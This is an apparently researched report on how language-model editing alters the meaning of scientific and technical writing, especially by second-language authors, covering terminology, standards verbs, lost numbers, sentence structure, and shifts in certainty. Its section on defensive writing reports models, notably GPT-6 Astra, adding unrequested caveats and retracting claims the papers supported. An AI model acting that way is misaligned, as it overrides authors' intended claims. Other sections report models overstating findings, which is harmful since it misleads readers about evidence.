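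The finding about flags is the most likely to hold up, because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste and agrees with Su and Cardie's results. The percentages could be quite different with another paper or a current model.

### One term for one thing

Technical writers repeat terms on purpose, even though many writers learn at school not to repeat a word. A reader may take a new term for a new thing. For example, a draft might read, "We weighed each plate. After the test we cleaned the plate and weighed it again." If a rewrite changes "cleaned the plate" to "cleaned the panel", the reader has to work out whether the panel is the plate or something the plate was attached to.

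The damage is greater when both words have technical definitions. "Precision" and "accuracy" are near-synonyms in ordinary English. In measurement, precision is how closely repeated readings agree and accuracy is how close they are to the true value, so an instrument can have either without the other.

Models tend to replace simple words with more sophisticated ones, which makes such substitutions more likely. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports that polishing did this consistently in papers by both Chinese authors and native English speakers. The experiment measured vocabulary as a whole, not whether the models kept technical terms.

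In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite claims from scientific papers in response to several kinds of request, always with an instruction to preserve the meaning. One claim described the participants in a health survey. Every rewrite kept the claim's numbers, but some changed its terms. When asked to correct the grammar, the model changed almost nothing. When asked to improve the fluency, it changed "duration of smoking" to "smoking history", and when asked to impress reviewers, it changed "participants" to "cohort". In epidemiology, a cohort is usually a group that researchers follow over time, so the new word may suggest a different study design.

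Four language-processing researchers also compared 282 altered claims with the originals and judged that 81.8% had kept their meaning. Among claims altered in response to the request to impress reviewers, 74.5% had. These are among the few measured rates for scientific claims, but they do not apply to ordinary polishing. The sample excluded the grammar and fluency requests, and some claims differed from the original by a single inserted word. The researchers also often disagreed about which claims had changed.

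### What "shall", "should" and "may" require

In a research paper, "may" usually expresses uncertainty. In a technical standard it gives permission. The international rules for drafting standards, as reproduced in the Linux Foundation's *Chapter 4. Definitions*, assign each such verb a fixed meaning:

| Word | Meaning in a standard |
|---|---|
| shall | requirement |
| shall not | prohibition |
| should | recommendation |
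| may | permission |
| need not | no requirement |
| can | ability or possibility |

In a standard, changing "should" to "shall" turns advice into an obligation, so a manufacturer who ignored the advice no longer complies. KAN (2015), a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, urges committees to choose these verbs carefully to avoid leaving unintended room for interpretation.

English "must not" is a false friend for German speakers because it forbids, whereas German "muss nicht" means "does not have to". A German-speaking engineer might write "The operator must not clean the plate before coating" when they mean that the operator need not clean it. A model that follows the conventions of standards might change this to "The operator shall not clean the plate before coating", which is correct in style but prohibits something the engineer meant to leave to the operator.

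Even replacing a word with an apparent equivalent can break an organisation's rules. Under the drafting rules of the engineering association IEEE, reproduced in Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, authors may use "must" only for unavoidable situations, not for requirements. Guidelines from OASIS, a consortium that publishes software standards, let authors choose between two sets of requirement words but not mix them. The words in one set have their defined force only in capitals, so a model that changed "MUST" to "must" in a document using that set would remove the requirement.

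*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence about how models use such words. It compared stories, answers and essays by people and by models. The models used "should" and "have to" less than people did, but they generally used words that are more formal, such as "must" and "cannot", at least as often. If the same preference affects editing, recommendations would be at particular risk when a model rewrites a standard. But the models in that study wrote new text, and none of it was a standard.

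Rewriting software requirements is closer to the subject of this report. *ImReq* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites weak requirements. It can supply a missing subject or "shall", and it can add a testable condition. In an invented example, it might add "for 1,000 hours" to "The coating shall resist sea water". That improves the requirement only if someone has decided on 1,000 hours. The tool leaves the final decision to the user, and *ImReq* warns that a rewrite can score as very similar to the original and still contain a new negation or a different number.

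In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), most participants reported no problem with a model's revisions of their own requirements. Nine comments mentioned lost meaning, lost focus or drift from the topic. One participant said that the model had replaced words that were meant to stay, and another said that it had missed the core of the requirement. These judgements are valuable because the participants knew what they had meant, but they cover only the changes that the participants noticed.

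### Numbers, conditions and sources

A specification can also change through a very small edit to a unit, a condition, a scope word or a source. These examples are invented:

| Detail | Draft | Rewrite | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | "The coating is 5 mil thick." | "The coating is 5 mm thick." | A mil is a thousandth of an inch, so the coating is now about 40 times as thick |
| Condition | "The coating holds up to 60 °C if the plate is dry." | "The coating withstands temperatures of up to 60 °C." | The claim now covers wet plates |
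| Scope word | "Only welded plates need a second layer." | "Welded plates only need a second layer." | The sentence no longer exempts other plates |
| Source | "Weber found that zinc protects steel." | "Zinc protects steel." | The reader cannot trace the claim |

Every rewrite in the table is grammatical, and a reader without the draft would have little reason to doubt any of them.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement of lost details, which includes much newer models than GPT-4o. In the study, 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrote 4,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS. The average share of an abstract's numbers that reappeared in the rewrite ranged from 75% for Llama 4 Maverick to 90% for Muse-Glimmer. About a third of the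 abstracts contained no numbers and automatically scored 100%. Without them, the averages would be roughly 63% and 86%.

Names and acronyms fared no better. The average share of capitalised terms that reappeared ranged from 70% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 87% for Qwen2.5.

These losses are probably larger than those from ordinary polishing. The models first reduced each abstract to a list of key points and then expanded the list into a new abstract for general readers, so many details could have disappeared in the first step. The count also required an exact match, so "0.37" rewritten as "37%" counted as a loss. The abstracts dated from 2009 to 2018 and had already been through a journal's editorial process. The study did not separate them by the authors' first language.

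Some of the changes were real errors, though. Two readers compared 80 of the GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick rewrites with the originals. One rewrite had dropped the name of a method, and another described a titration procedure that was not in the original. A third had changed the scope of a finding from Eurasians to "Europeans and East Asians". The readers recorded such changes as recurring types but did not count how often each type occurred.

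Newer models did not consistently keep more numbers or capitalised terms. Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23, kept the most numbers, but GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's three latest versions in the study, kept the fewest capitalised terms, and the much older Qwen2.5 kept the most. Abstracts seldom cite other work, so the experiment provides little evidence about missing citations. The best evidence on those is still the single Ugandan manuscript that lost ten pieces of information.

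## Changes in how certain a claim sounds

A rewrite can keep every number, term and citation in a report and still change how sure the author sounds. In the coating report, the rewrite changed "may reduce" to "reduces", which was an error because the engineer had real doubts. But a model can only infer a writer's certainty from the wording, which is a poor guide when the writer is using a second language.

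### Why hedging is hard in a second language

In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) distinguishes how well the evidence supports a claim from how strongly the author states it. To hedge well, a writer has to judge the evidence and then find words of matching strength. An engineer writing in a second language can judge the evidence correctly and still choose English words that are too strong or too weak.

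Chen, in the *Arizona Working Papers in SLAT*, cites a count of more than 350 English words and phrases that express doubt or certainty, and adds that traditional writing classes and textbooks give them little attention. Habits from a first language can also mislead writers. In the studies that Thelwall reviews, academic texts in English contained more hedges than comparable texts in Malay or Spanish, and German articles on applied linguistics contained more than Chinese ones. Someone who follows Spanish conventions in English may therefore sound more certain than they intend.

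Most of the classic research found that second-language writers of English sound too certain. In 1997, Hyland and Milton compared exam scripts by high-school students in Hong Kong with scripts by British students. Vandenhoek, in *Epistemic Markers in NS and NNS Academic Writing* (2018), describes this as one of the largest studies of its kind and writes that non-native writers tend to overstate their claims and use a narrower range of hedges. In *Differences in Hedging in L1 and L2 English Essays Across Two Genres* (2016), Brooke also describes non-native writers' hedges as less sophisticated. But much of this evidence comes from students, and Vandenhoek notes that few studies had looked at advanced students, so it may not apply to experienced researchers.

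Second-language speakers can also hedge more than native speakers. *A contrastive study of hedging in English and Chinese academic spoken discourse* found that, in academic speech, people using English as a shared second language hedged more often than native English speakers or native Mandarin speakers, but with less variety.

When a writer uses only a narrow range of hedges, a model editing the text may replace one with a hedge that changes the claim. For example, an engineer might write "Maybe the zinc causes the effect" because "maybe" is the hedge that comes to mind. To make the sentence more formal, a model might change it to "The zinc likely causes the effect". Both sentences are hedged, but "likely" puts the chance above one half, which the engineer didn't claim.

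*Hedging in Language Revisers' Hands* examined research papers by three non-native writers and interviewed the native English speakers who revised them. The revisers changed few hedges because they assumed that the writers could best judge what was appropriate. They stepped in only where a hedge seemed incorrect or unnatural. The study also found that some hedges showed openness about what the writers knew, while others were there for tact or self-protection. An editor can't tell from the word "perhaps" alone whether it is polite or reports real doubt. Deleting it may do little harm in the first case but changes the claim in the second.

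### How to measure a shift in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models change the certainty of a text when they reword it. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. If x is the original and x′ is the rewrite, the change is

δ = c(x′) − c(x)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the original. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero, however small or large the shift. It has an upward part (δ > 0) and a downward part (δ < 0). If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their originals and 20 sound less certain, the distortion is 50%.

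Nobody can measure c directly from a sentence, so the researchers compared texts in pairs. GPT-5.4 mini received an original and its rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B" and judged which one stated the main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two answers favoured different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

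The researchers then had 129 people judge a sample of the same 240 pairs. The annotators agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's judgements correlated with the annotators' average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual annotator. The model therefore predicts a group's judgements at least as well as one reader does. All the annotators lived in the United States and had a degree, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the texts.

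In an early test with three answer options, GPT-5.4 mini recognised 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. It also reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, and labelled nine of them as increases. Some of those pairs may have differed, since the researchers often disagreed about them. Even so, a measured distortion of 10% or 15% could be mostly noise.

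### How often rewrites sound more certain

Five models rewrote 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They paraphrased both sets, and also rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites with a shift in certainty, and the number of upward shifts for each downward one.

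| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Up per down, science | Up per down, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
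| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often, and on the X-ray sentences Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. One paper concluded that vitamin D and exercise "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat, and Claude Haiku wrote that they "significantly reduced" it. This paraphrase turned a prediction into a result, and a reader could take "significantly" to mean that the result had passed a statistical test.

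This tilt toward certainty could come from an uneven mix of source texts, because a heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the least certain quarter of the findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, but the models lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that already sounded certain.

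These percentages are too high to use as estimates for polishing. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings told the models to avoid copying phrases from the original, so they could not leave "these results suggest" in place, whereas someone who asks for a polish wants good phrases to stay. The prompt for X-ray paraphrases had no such rule, which may partly explain why distortion was lower there. Belem and colleagues suggest another reason: models were trained on similar scientific claims and revert to familiar phrasing, but a finding about one patient's lungs is new to them.

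Many of the shifts were also slight. When the researchers counted only news rewrites that the judge called "clearly" more or less certain, distortion fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Using an older classifier that scores each text separately, the researchers found distortion in 25–36% of the scientific paraphrases, again with more increases than decreases for four of the models. The tendency to raise certainty is therefore fairly well established for these models, but the amount of distortion depends heavily on how it is measured.

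Shortening explains some of the increases in certainty, since hedges are easy to cut, and shorter rewrites tended to sound more certain. But among news rewrites within one word of the original length, several models still raised certainty in 45% to 55% of cases. A model can strengthen a claim by replacing one verb with another, as Gemini did when it changed "we show" to "our analysis proves".

### Science journalists, larger models and whole abstracts

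Human writers also change the certainty of what they report. Belem and colleagues took the scientific findings from a dataset that pairs each one with a sentence from a real news story, and they ran the same judge on the journalists' sentences. The judge detected a shift in certainty in 23.9% of those sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites.

This comparison probably makes the journalists look better than it should. They may have read the whole paper or interviewed its authors, and nobody asked them to rewrite a particular sentence. The researchers also kept only pairs in which human raters thought the news sentence closely matched the finding. That filter would have removed many of the journalists' looser versions, but the researchers kept every rewrite by a model. A fair test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions.

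The five models in the table are mostly small or old, so the researchers repeated two of the tasks with larger ones. For news rewriting, distortion was lower with Claude Opus 4.7 (55.7%) than with Claude Haiku 4.5 (74.8%), but GPT-5.4 (46.1%) did no better than GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 made 15.1% of the findings more certain and about 31% less certain, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. On X-ray paraphrases, all three models raised certainty more often.

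Single sentences leave out the context a model would normally have, so Belem and colleagues also used 500 complete abstracts from 2020. They asked the models either to rephrase each abstract at about the same length or to summarise it in one sentence. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, depending on the model, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Rephrasing a whole abstract in an academic tone is the closest of these tasks to what an L2 writer asks for, but the published rates combine it with the one-sentence summaries, which have little room for hedges. The researchers also have not checked this version of the judge against human readers.

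### Five paraphrases in a row

Writers often run a text through a model more than once. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions. They then compared each version with the original.

When models paraphrased scientific findings repeatedly, most of the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase. For X-ray sentences, however, the share that sounded more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku made 20% of them sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain barely changed for any model.

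One X-ray sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small collections of fluid around the lungs). In later versions the effusions "may be present", and then they "are present". A writer who compared each version only with the one before it might well accept the change from "could" to "may". The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific findings did, so they had more hedges to lose. The researchers offer this as a possible reason for the difference between the two sets, but they did not test it.

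### Asking the model to preserve certainty

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to change how certain a claim sounds. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to the prompts for scientific findings: to preserve the semantics of the text, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty in the original.

With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two reduced increases and decreases in certainty about equally. Only the third, an explicit request to preserve certainty, made the models strengthen claims about as often as they weakened them.

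An even balance between overstated and understated certainty helps someone who reads a thousand rewritten findings, because the errors partly cancel out. It helps the author of one paper much less, because each sentence still has roughly a 40% chance, on this measure, of sounding either more or less certain than before. An instruction may work better in ordinary polishing, where the model can keep the author's words, but this experiment did not test that.

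### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If models tend to remove hedges, published papers should contain fewer of them now than they did before chatbots. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) counted ten hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 per 1,000 words in papers submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 1.45 in those submitted after it. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words.

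Hedging fell by 31.1% at the NeurIPS conference and 20.7% at ICLR, so a change in the mix of conferences cannot explain the fall. The fall is small in absolute terms, though. With an average abstract length of 177 words, it amounts to about one fewer hedge per 13 abstracts.

Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research culture would also have increased assertive words, and that the pattern fits models removing cautious wording. That inference is weak, because authors could easily start hedging less without using "prove" more. Hedging was also declining before chatbots existed. Thelwall cites a study of 2,652 *Science* articles that found hedges became less common between 1997 and 2021. Jang and colleagues also did not know which authors had used a model or what their first languages were. Their figures are consistent with the rewriting experiments, but are not enough on their own to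 establish that models caused the decline in hedging.

### When a model makes claims weaker

Models can also make an author sound less sure. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to each revise 77 paragraphs so that they would hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT. Eight of the models were versions of GPT, from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, and four were from other companies. The models saw one paragraph at a time, with a phrase about where it came from in the paper.

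The researchers call a change defensive if it narrows or questions a claim and nothing in the material that the model received supports it. They counted such changes in two ways, with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, doing the classification. The first way was to look for sentences with ungrounded qualifications, which come in three kinds. The examples here are invented and use the coating report:

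| Kind of qualification | Example |
|---|---|
| A statement of what the results do not show | "These tests do not by themselves establish that the zinc causes the effect." |
| A doubt that the source does not raise | "Differences in plate thickness may have influenced the results." |
| A vague limit on scope | "In the evaluated settings, the coating reduces corrosion." |

The rate of ungrounded qualifications is the number of such sentences per 100 words. When the researchers planted 308 of these sentences in real paragraphs, the classifier found 97% of them. It wrongly flagged 6% of other planted sentences, which made ordinary claims or stated limitations already in the source.

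The second way was to list the claims in each original paragraph and track what happened to each one. A revision could leave a claim as it was, strengthen it, weaken it, limit it to the tested settings, remove it, or retract it by stating that it does not hold or that nobody has shown it. Liao and colleagues call a claim softened if it was weakened or limited. Different classifiers agreed less about claims than about sentences. They disagreed mostly about whether a revision had weakened a claim or retracted it, so the exact retraction rates are uncertain.

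The authors' paragraphs contained 0.04 qualifications per 100 words. The rates for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 were similar, at 0.02 and 0.05, but GPT-5.5 reached 0.29 and GPT-6 Astra 0.94. Almost every GPT-6 Astra paragraph that analysed results contained at least one ungrounded qualification. GPT-6 Astra also softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%, while no other model retracted more than 1%. In one paper, the authors wrote that their results "imply that ACML [their method] is a general model". GPT-6 Astra replaced this with a statement that the findings "do not establish general applicability".

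GPT-6 Astra could also write defensively without an author's paragraph to revise or any mention of review. Every discussion paragraph it wrote from a list of a paper's methods and results contained at least one ungrounded qualification.

### The request makes most of the difference

Liao and colleagues then varied the request. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, the most defensive of the models:

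| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a leading conference | 11% | 0.0% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

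The first two rows are reassuring for a writer who only wants better English. When asked only to polish, all 12 models used between 0.02 and 0.06 qualifications per 100 words, about as many as the authors did. In the comparison of requests across six of the models, polishing softened between 3% and 11% of claims. Mentioning a conference in the request made little difference.

The last two requests ask the model to check claims against evidence, but it had only one paragraph, and the experiments that would support or undermine those claims were elsewhere in the paper. A writer who pastes a single paragraph into a chat window and asks for "accurate" wording creates the same problem.

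Reviewing and revising in a loop had a stronger effect. In each of three rounds, a model listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, then revised the paragraph to address them. After one round, the three GPT models in this test had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. In one revision, a model replaced the claim that the authors' network "has better stability properties" with a statement that they "do not claim" this.

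By the third round, the paragraphs had grown to two or three times their original length, but the retraction rates had hardly changed since the first round for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had fallen from 25% to 17% for GPT-6 Astra. One reason is that the models had dropped more of the original claims, and a dropped claim cannot count as retracted. They had dropped 7% to 9% of the claims after one round and 24% to 30% after three. When models only polished the paragraph in each of three rounds, they added almost no qualifications, retracted fewer than 1% of the claims and dropped at most 2%.

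### Was the caution justified?

A model that weakens an exaggerated claim may be helping the author. To find out how often this happened, Liao and colleagues had two PhD students read the full papers and judge how GPT-6 Astra had treated 58 claims when asked to address reviewers' likely concerns. Most of these claims were ones the classifier had marked as retracted.

The students agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims. They both considered 28 of these changes warranted and 10 unnecessary, and disagreed or gave other answers about the rest. All 20 changes to claims that both students found overstated or contradicted by the paper were warranted. But the model also weakened four claims that the paper supported. One was that the journal *eLife*'s summaries for lay readers are simpler than those of other publications. The paper's readability scores confirmed this, but the model rewrote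 the claim to say that the evidence could not establish it.

The added qualifications were worse. The students examined 60 of them and agreed that 36 were redundant, meaning that a careful reader would learn nothing from them. They agreed that 16 were warranted and three were wrong.

A warranted change can still be meaning drift, because the revised text no longer states what the author meant. If the model is right, the author should probably accept the change. But that is a decision about the science, and an author who thinks they are getting help with their English may not notice the need to make it.

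Two AI reviewers scored the cautious versions, which addressed reviewers' concerns, between 0.7 and 1.3 points higher out of 10 than the same writers' polished paragraphs. When Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications, the overall score fell by 0.82 points on average. Part of that drop may be due to lost content, since the cuts also shortened the text by about a fifth, but the score still fell by 0.41 points in the third of cases where the cuts were smallest.

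Four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's versions disagreed with the AI reviewers. They rated the cautious paragraphs 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for the polished ones. Their rating of how certain the authors seemed was also lower for the cautious paragraphs, at 3.38 out of 5 compared with 4.35. Four readers are too few to generalize from, but an author who relies on a chatbot's scores to revise a draft before submission could add caveats that make the paper harder to read and the findings sound weaker than they are.

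### Why the two experiments disagree

Belem and colleagues found mostly rising certainty and Liao and colleagues found falling certainty, but the two teams gave models different tasks, and neither task was a simple request to polish the text. When a model has to reword a sentence without copying its phrases, it must replace every hedge, and the replacement may sound more certain. Revising to satisfy a reviewer may instead lead a model to add caution.

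The models differed too. The main results of Belem and colleagues come from smaller or older models, and their one large GPT model already tended to lower certainty when rewriting news. Liao and colleagues saw softening increase from GPT-5.2 onwards and peak in GPT-6 Astra, while Claude and DeepSeek models stayed much closer to the authors' level of certainty. Whether a model strengthens or softens a writer's claims may therefore depend on which company made it and on the version.

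The measures also capture different things. If a model changed "may reduce" to "reduces" while polishing, Belem and colleagues would count an increase in certainty. In the other experiment, the rate of ungrounded qualifications would not change, because it counts only caution that is present in the text. The claim tracker would mark the claim as stronger, but Liao and colleagues do not report how many claims became stronger under any request. In their polishing test, around nine in ten claims were neither softened nor retracted, but that group includes any that the models strengthened as well as those they kept intact. The finding that polishing adds almost no caution therefore does not rule out that it removes some.

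A model can remove one hedge and add another in the same paragraph. In an engineer's report on a coating, for example, it might change "may reduce" to "reduces" in the first sentence and add to the last that further tests are necessary. The number of hedges would stay the same, but the main claim would be too strong, and the engineer would appear to call for tests that they may not think necessary.

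Both sets of results would make sense if models imitate the kind of text that a request suggests. Science journalism favours confident statements, and authors who answer reviewers concede points. Belem and colleagues suggest part of this explanation, that models apply a genre's conventions however certain the original is. The explanation works less well for ordinary scientific paraphrases, because scientific papers normally hedge.

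Training on people's preferences is another possible explanation. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering, which found that models favoured expressions of certainty after such training and that human raters gave lower ratings to expressions of doubt. In *Taking a stance*, essays that ChatGPT wrote from scratch contained fewer markers of certainty and doubt than essays by British school students. Neither result concerns rewriting, and a general tendency towards confidence would not explain GPT-6 Astra's results. Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with. They asked the models whether they agreed with each scientific finding and found almost no relation between the answers and the direction of the changes.

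Neither team separated its texts by the writers' first language, and both worked mainly from published papers or hospital reports, which are likely to be in better English than a second-language writer's first draft. A rough draft gives a model more sentences to restructure, and it may change a hedge in any of them. Second-language writers may therefore see larger shifts than these experiments measured, but nobody has tested this. Both experiments also measured changes against the original wording, which can itself misstate how certain the writer is. If an engineer writes "Eventually the effect comes from the zinc" but means "possibly", a rewrite that preserves the sentence's level of certainty will still sound more certain than the engineer intended.

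## Changes in sentence structure and order of argument

A rewrite can keep every hedge in a report and still change a claim, because readers also take meaning from how a writer connects and orders the parts of a text. Suppose the engineer who tested the coating writes this (the example is invented):

> We changed the sea water on day 10. The corrosion slowed.

An engineer might write that they changed the sea water on day 10 and that the corrosion slowed. A model asked to improve the flow might return "Changing the sea water on day 10 slowed the corrosion," which adds a causal claim that the engineer did not make. The claim may be true, but the laboratory could also have been colder that week. A reader of the draft might suspect that the change of water helped, but would know that this was their own inference.

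A model can merge the sentences without adding a cause, depending on how it joins them:

| Version | Relation between the events |
|---|---|
| "We changed the sea water on day 10. The corrosion slowed." | Sequence |
| "After we changed the sea water on day 10, the corrosion slowed." | Sequence, with a stronger hint of a cause |
| "We changed the sea water on day 10, thereby slowing the corrosion." | Cause |
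| "Changing the sea water on day 10 slowed the corrosion." | Cause, and "we" is gone |

Replacing "and" with "because" or "so" carries the same risk. "And" can join two events that merely happened together, so the replacement may add a causal link that the writer did not intend.

### Emphasis and agents

Readers expect familiar context at the start of a sentence and new or important information at the end, as Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues explain in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). The sentences "The coating slowed corrosion, but it cracked in the cold" and "Although it cracked in the cold, the coating slowed corrosion" report the same facts, but the second puts the fault in a subordinate clause and ends on the success. A manager who read the second version could easily come away with a different view of the coating.

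*Voice Under Revision* (2026) gives an example of such a shift, which GPT-5.4 made after a general request to improve a personal story. The writer's sentence mentioned starting to date a friend and ended by saying that this was the year they finished school. The model moved the remark about school earlier, so the sentence ended on the relationship. This didn't harm the story, but in a lab report the last clause may hold the result that the author most wants readers to remember.

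Nominalisation, which turns a verb or adjective into a noun, can also hide who did what. "We excluded three plates" makes it clear that the team excluded them, but "the exclusion of three plates" could refer to a decision by the team, the supplier or a piece of software.

### Learners' essays edited by people and by models

*Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (Sung, Csuros and Sung, 2025) measured how much models restructure second-language writing. It used 656 essays by 328 college students from ten Asian countries and regions, who each wrote one essay on part-time jobs and one on banning smoking in restaurants. Five professional proofreaders, all native speakers, had already edited the essays for an existing collection. For the study, GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, proofread the same originals.

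The human proofreaders and the models received similar instructions to correct errors and inappropriate wording so that the essays became fully intelligible. Only the proofreaders were told not to rewrite the essays, add content or change the organisation, so some of the difference between people and models may come from the instructions.

The table shows the main results as effect sizes. Each is the average change from the original essay, divided by the variation the statistical model left unexplained. "n.s." means the change was not statistically significant.

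| Measure | Human | GPT-4o | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association between neighbouring words | 1.80 | 3.30 | 3.17 | 3.03 |
| Variety of words per 50-word stretch | n.s. | 2.20 | 2.63 | 3.41 |
| Number of different words | n.s. | 1.68 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Concreteness of words | n.s. | −0.83 | −0.67 | −1.11 |
| How common the content words are | n.s. | −0.54 | −0.47 | −0.67 |
| Number of clauses | n.s. | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
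| Share of clauses without a tensed verb | n.s. | 0.44 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Adjectives attached to nouns | n.s. | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Nominalisations | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 1.47 |
| "Be" as a main verb | n.s. | −0.63 | −0.47 | −0.94 |

The measure in the top row, mutual information, compares how often two words occur side by side with how often they would do so by chance. The usual formula is

MI = log₂ [ p(xy) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

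where p(xy) is the frequency of the pair and p(x) and p(y) are the frequencies of the separate words. "Strong coffee" scores higher than "powerful coffee". People and models both raised this score, as one would expect from anyone who replaces unidiomatic phrases.

Apart from that, the proofreaders barely changed most measures, while the models changed all of them. GPT-4o raised the number of different words in an average essay by about 20, although the essay grew by only about six words. In each 50-word stretch, it used three or four more different words than the student had. The models also packed more into noun phrases and used more clauses without a tensed verb, such as "slowing the corrosion". However, neither the proofreaders nor the models significantly changed the average length of a main clause with its subordinate clauses.

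Sung and colleagues began with 192 measures and kept 15, partly by discarding those on which the groups looked alike, so the table shows the largest differences between models and people rather than typical ones.

All three models changed every measure in the table in the same direction. The researchers also combined ten measures into a vocabulary score and a syntax score for each edited essay. Between models, the vocabulary scores correlated at 0.56 to 0.70 and the syntax scores at 0.53 to 0.65. Cronbach's alpha, which measures the consistency of several ratings of the same items, was 0.83 for vocabulary and 0.81 for syntax. Some of this agreement must come from the students' writing, since all three models edited the same drafts. The DeepSeek model is also derived from the Llama model, so those two are not independent.

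In the students' original texts, word association rose with their level of English, but the models raised it so much that weaker and stronger writers became harder to tell apart. Sung and colleagues worry that this makes it harder for teachers to assess a student's English. A researcher may benefit from hiding a low level of English, as long as the edited sentences keep the intended meaning.

### Restructured or changed?

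None of these measures can show whether the meaning changed. Rewriting "After we heated the plates, we weighed them" as "After heating the plates, we weighed them" adds a clause without a tensed verb but keeps the meaning. The count also rises if "After we changed the sea water, the corrosion slowed" becomes "Changing the sea water slowed the corrosion", but this rewrite adds the claim that the new water caused the slowing.

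Sung and colleagues' examples are more informative, although they chose them to illustrate grammar. One student wrote "become the social problem", and a model changed this to "become a significant social problem", which corrects the article but adds a judgement about the size of the problem. Another student's "is not the first" became "should not take precedence", which turns a statement into a recommendation.

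In a third example, "Because the company that need worker will ask the job experiences" became "Companies looking to hire often require prior work experience". The edited sentence is much easier to read, but it drops "because", so the reason becomes a separate fact unless a neighbouring sentence supplies the link. The edit also changed "ask" to "require", which is a stronger claim. Sung and colleagues did not systematically compare the meanings of the essays, so nobody knows how common such changes were.

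### How much human proofreaders change

People also differ widely in how much they edit. Harwood (2018), in *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master's essay?*, asked 14 people who proofread for students at UK universities to proofread the same essay as they usually would. A Chinese student had written it for a master's course and received a bare pass. The proofreaders made between 113 and 472 interventions in roughly 1,800 words.

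These totals include queries and comments. The proofreader with 113 interventions wrote 84 comments, many of them codes such as "WW" for "wrong word", and changed the text directly only 29 times. The proofreader with 472 made no comments. Few of the interventions were structural. Each proofreader reordered words or passages between 0 and 28 times and recombined sentences between 0 and 14 times.

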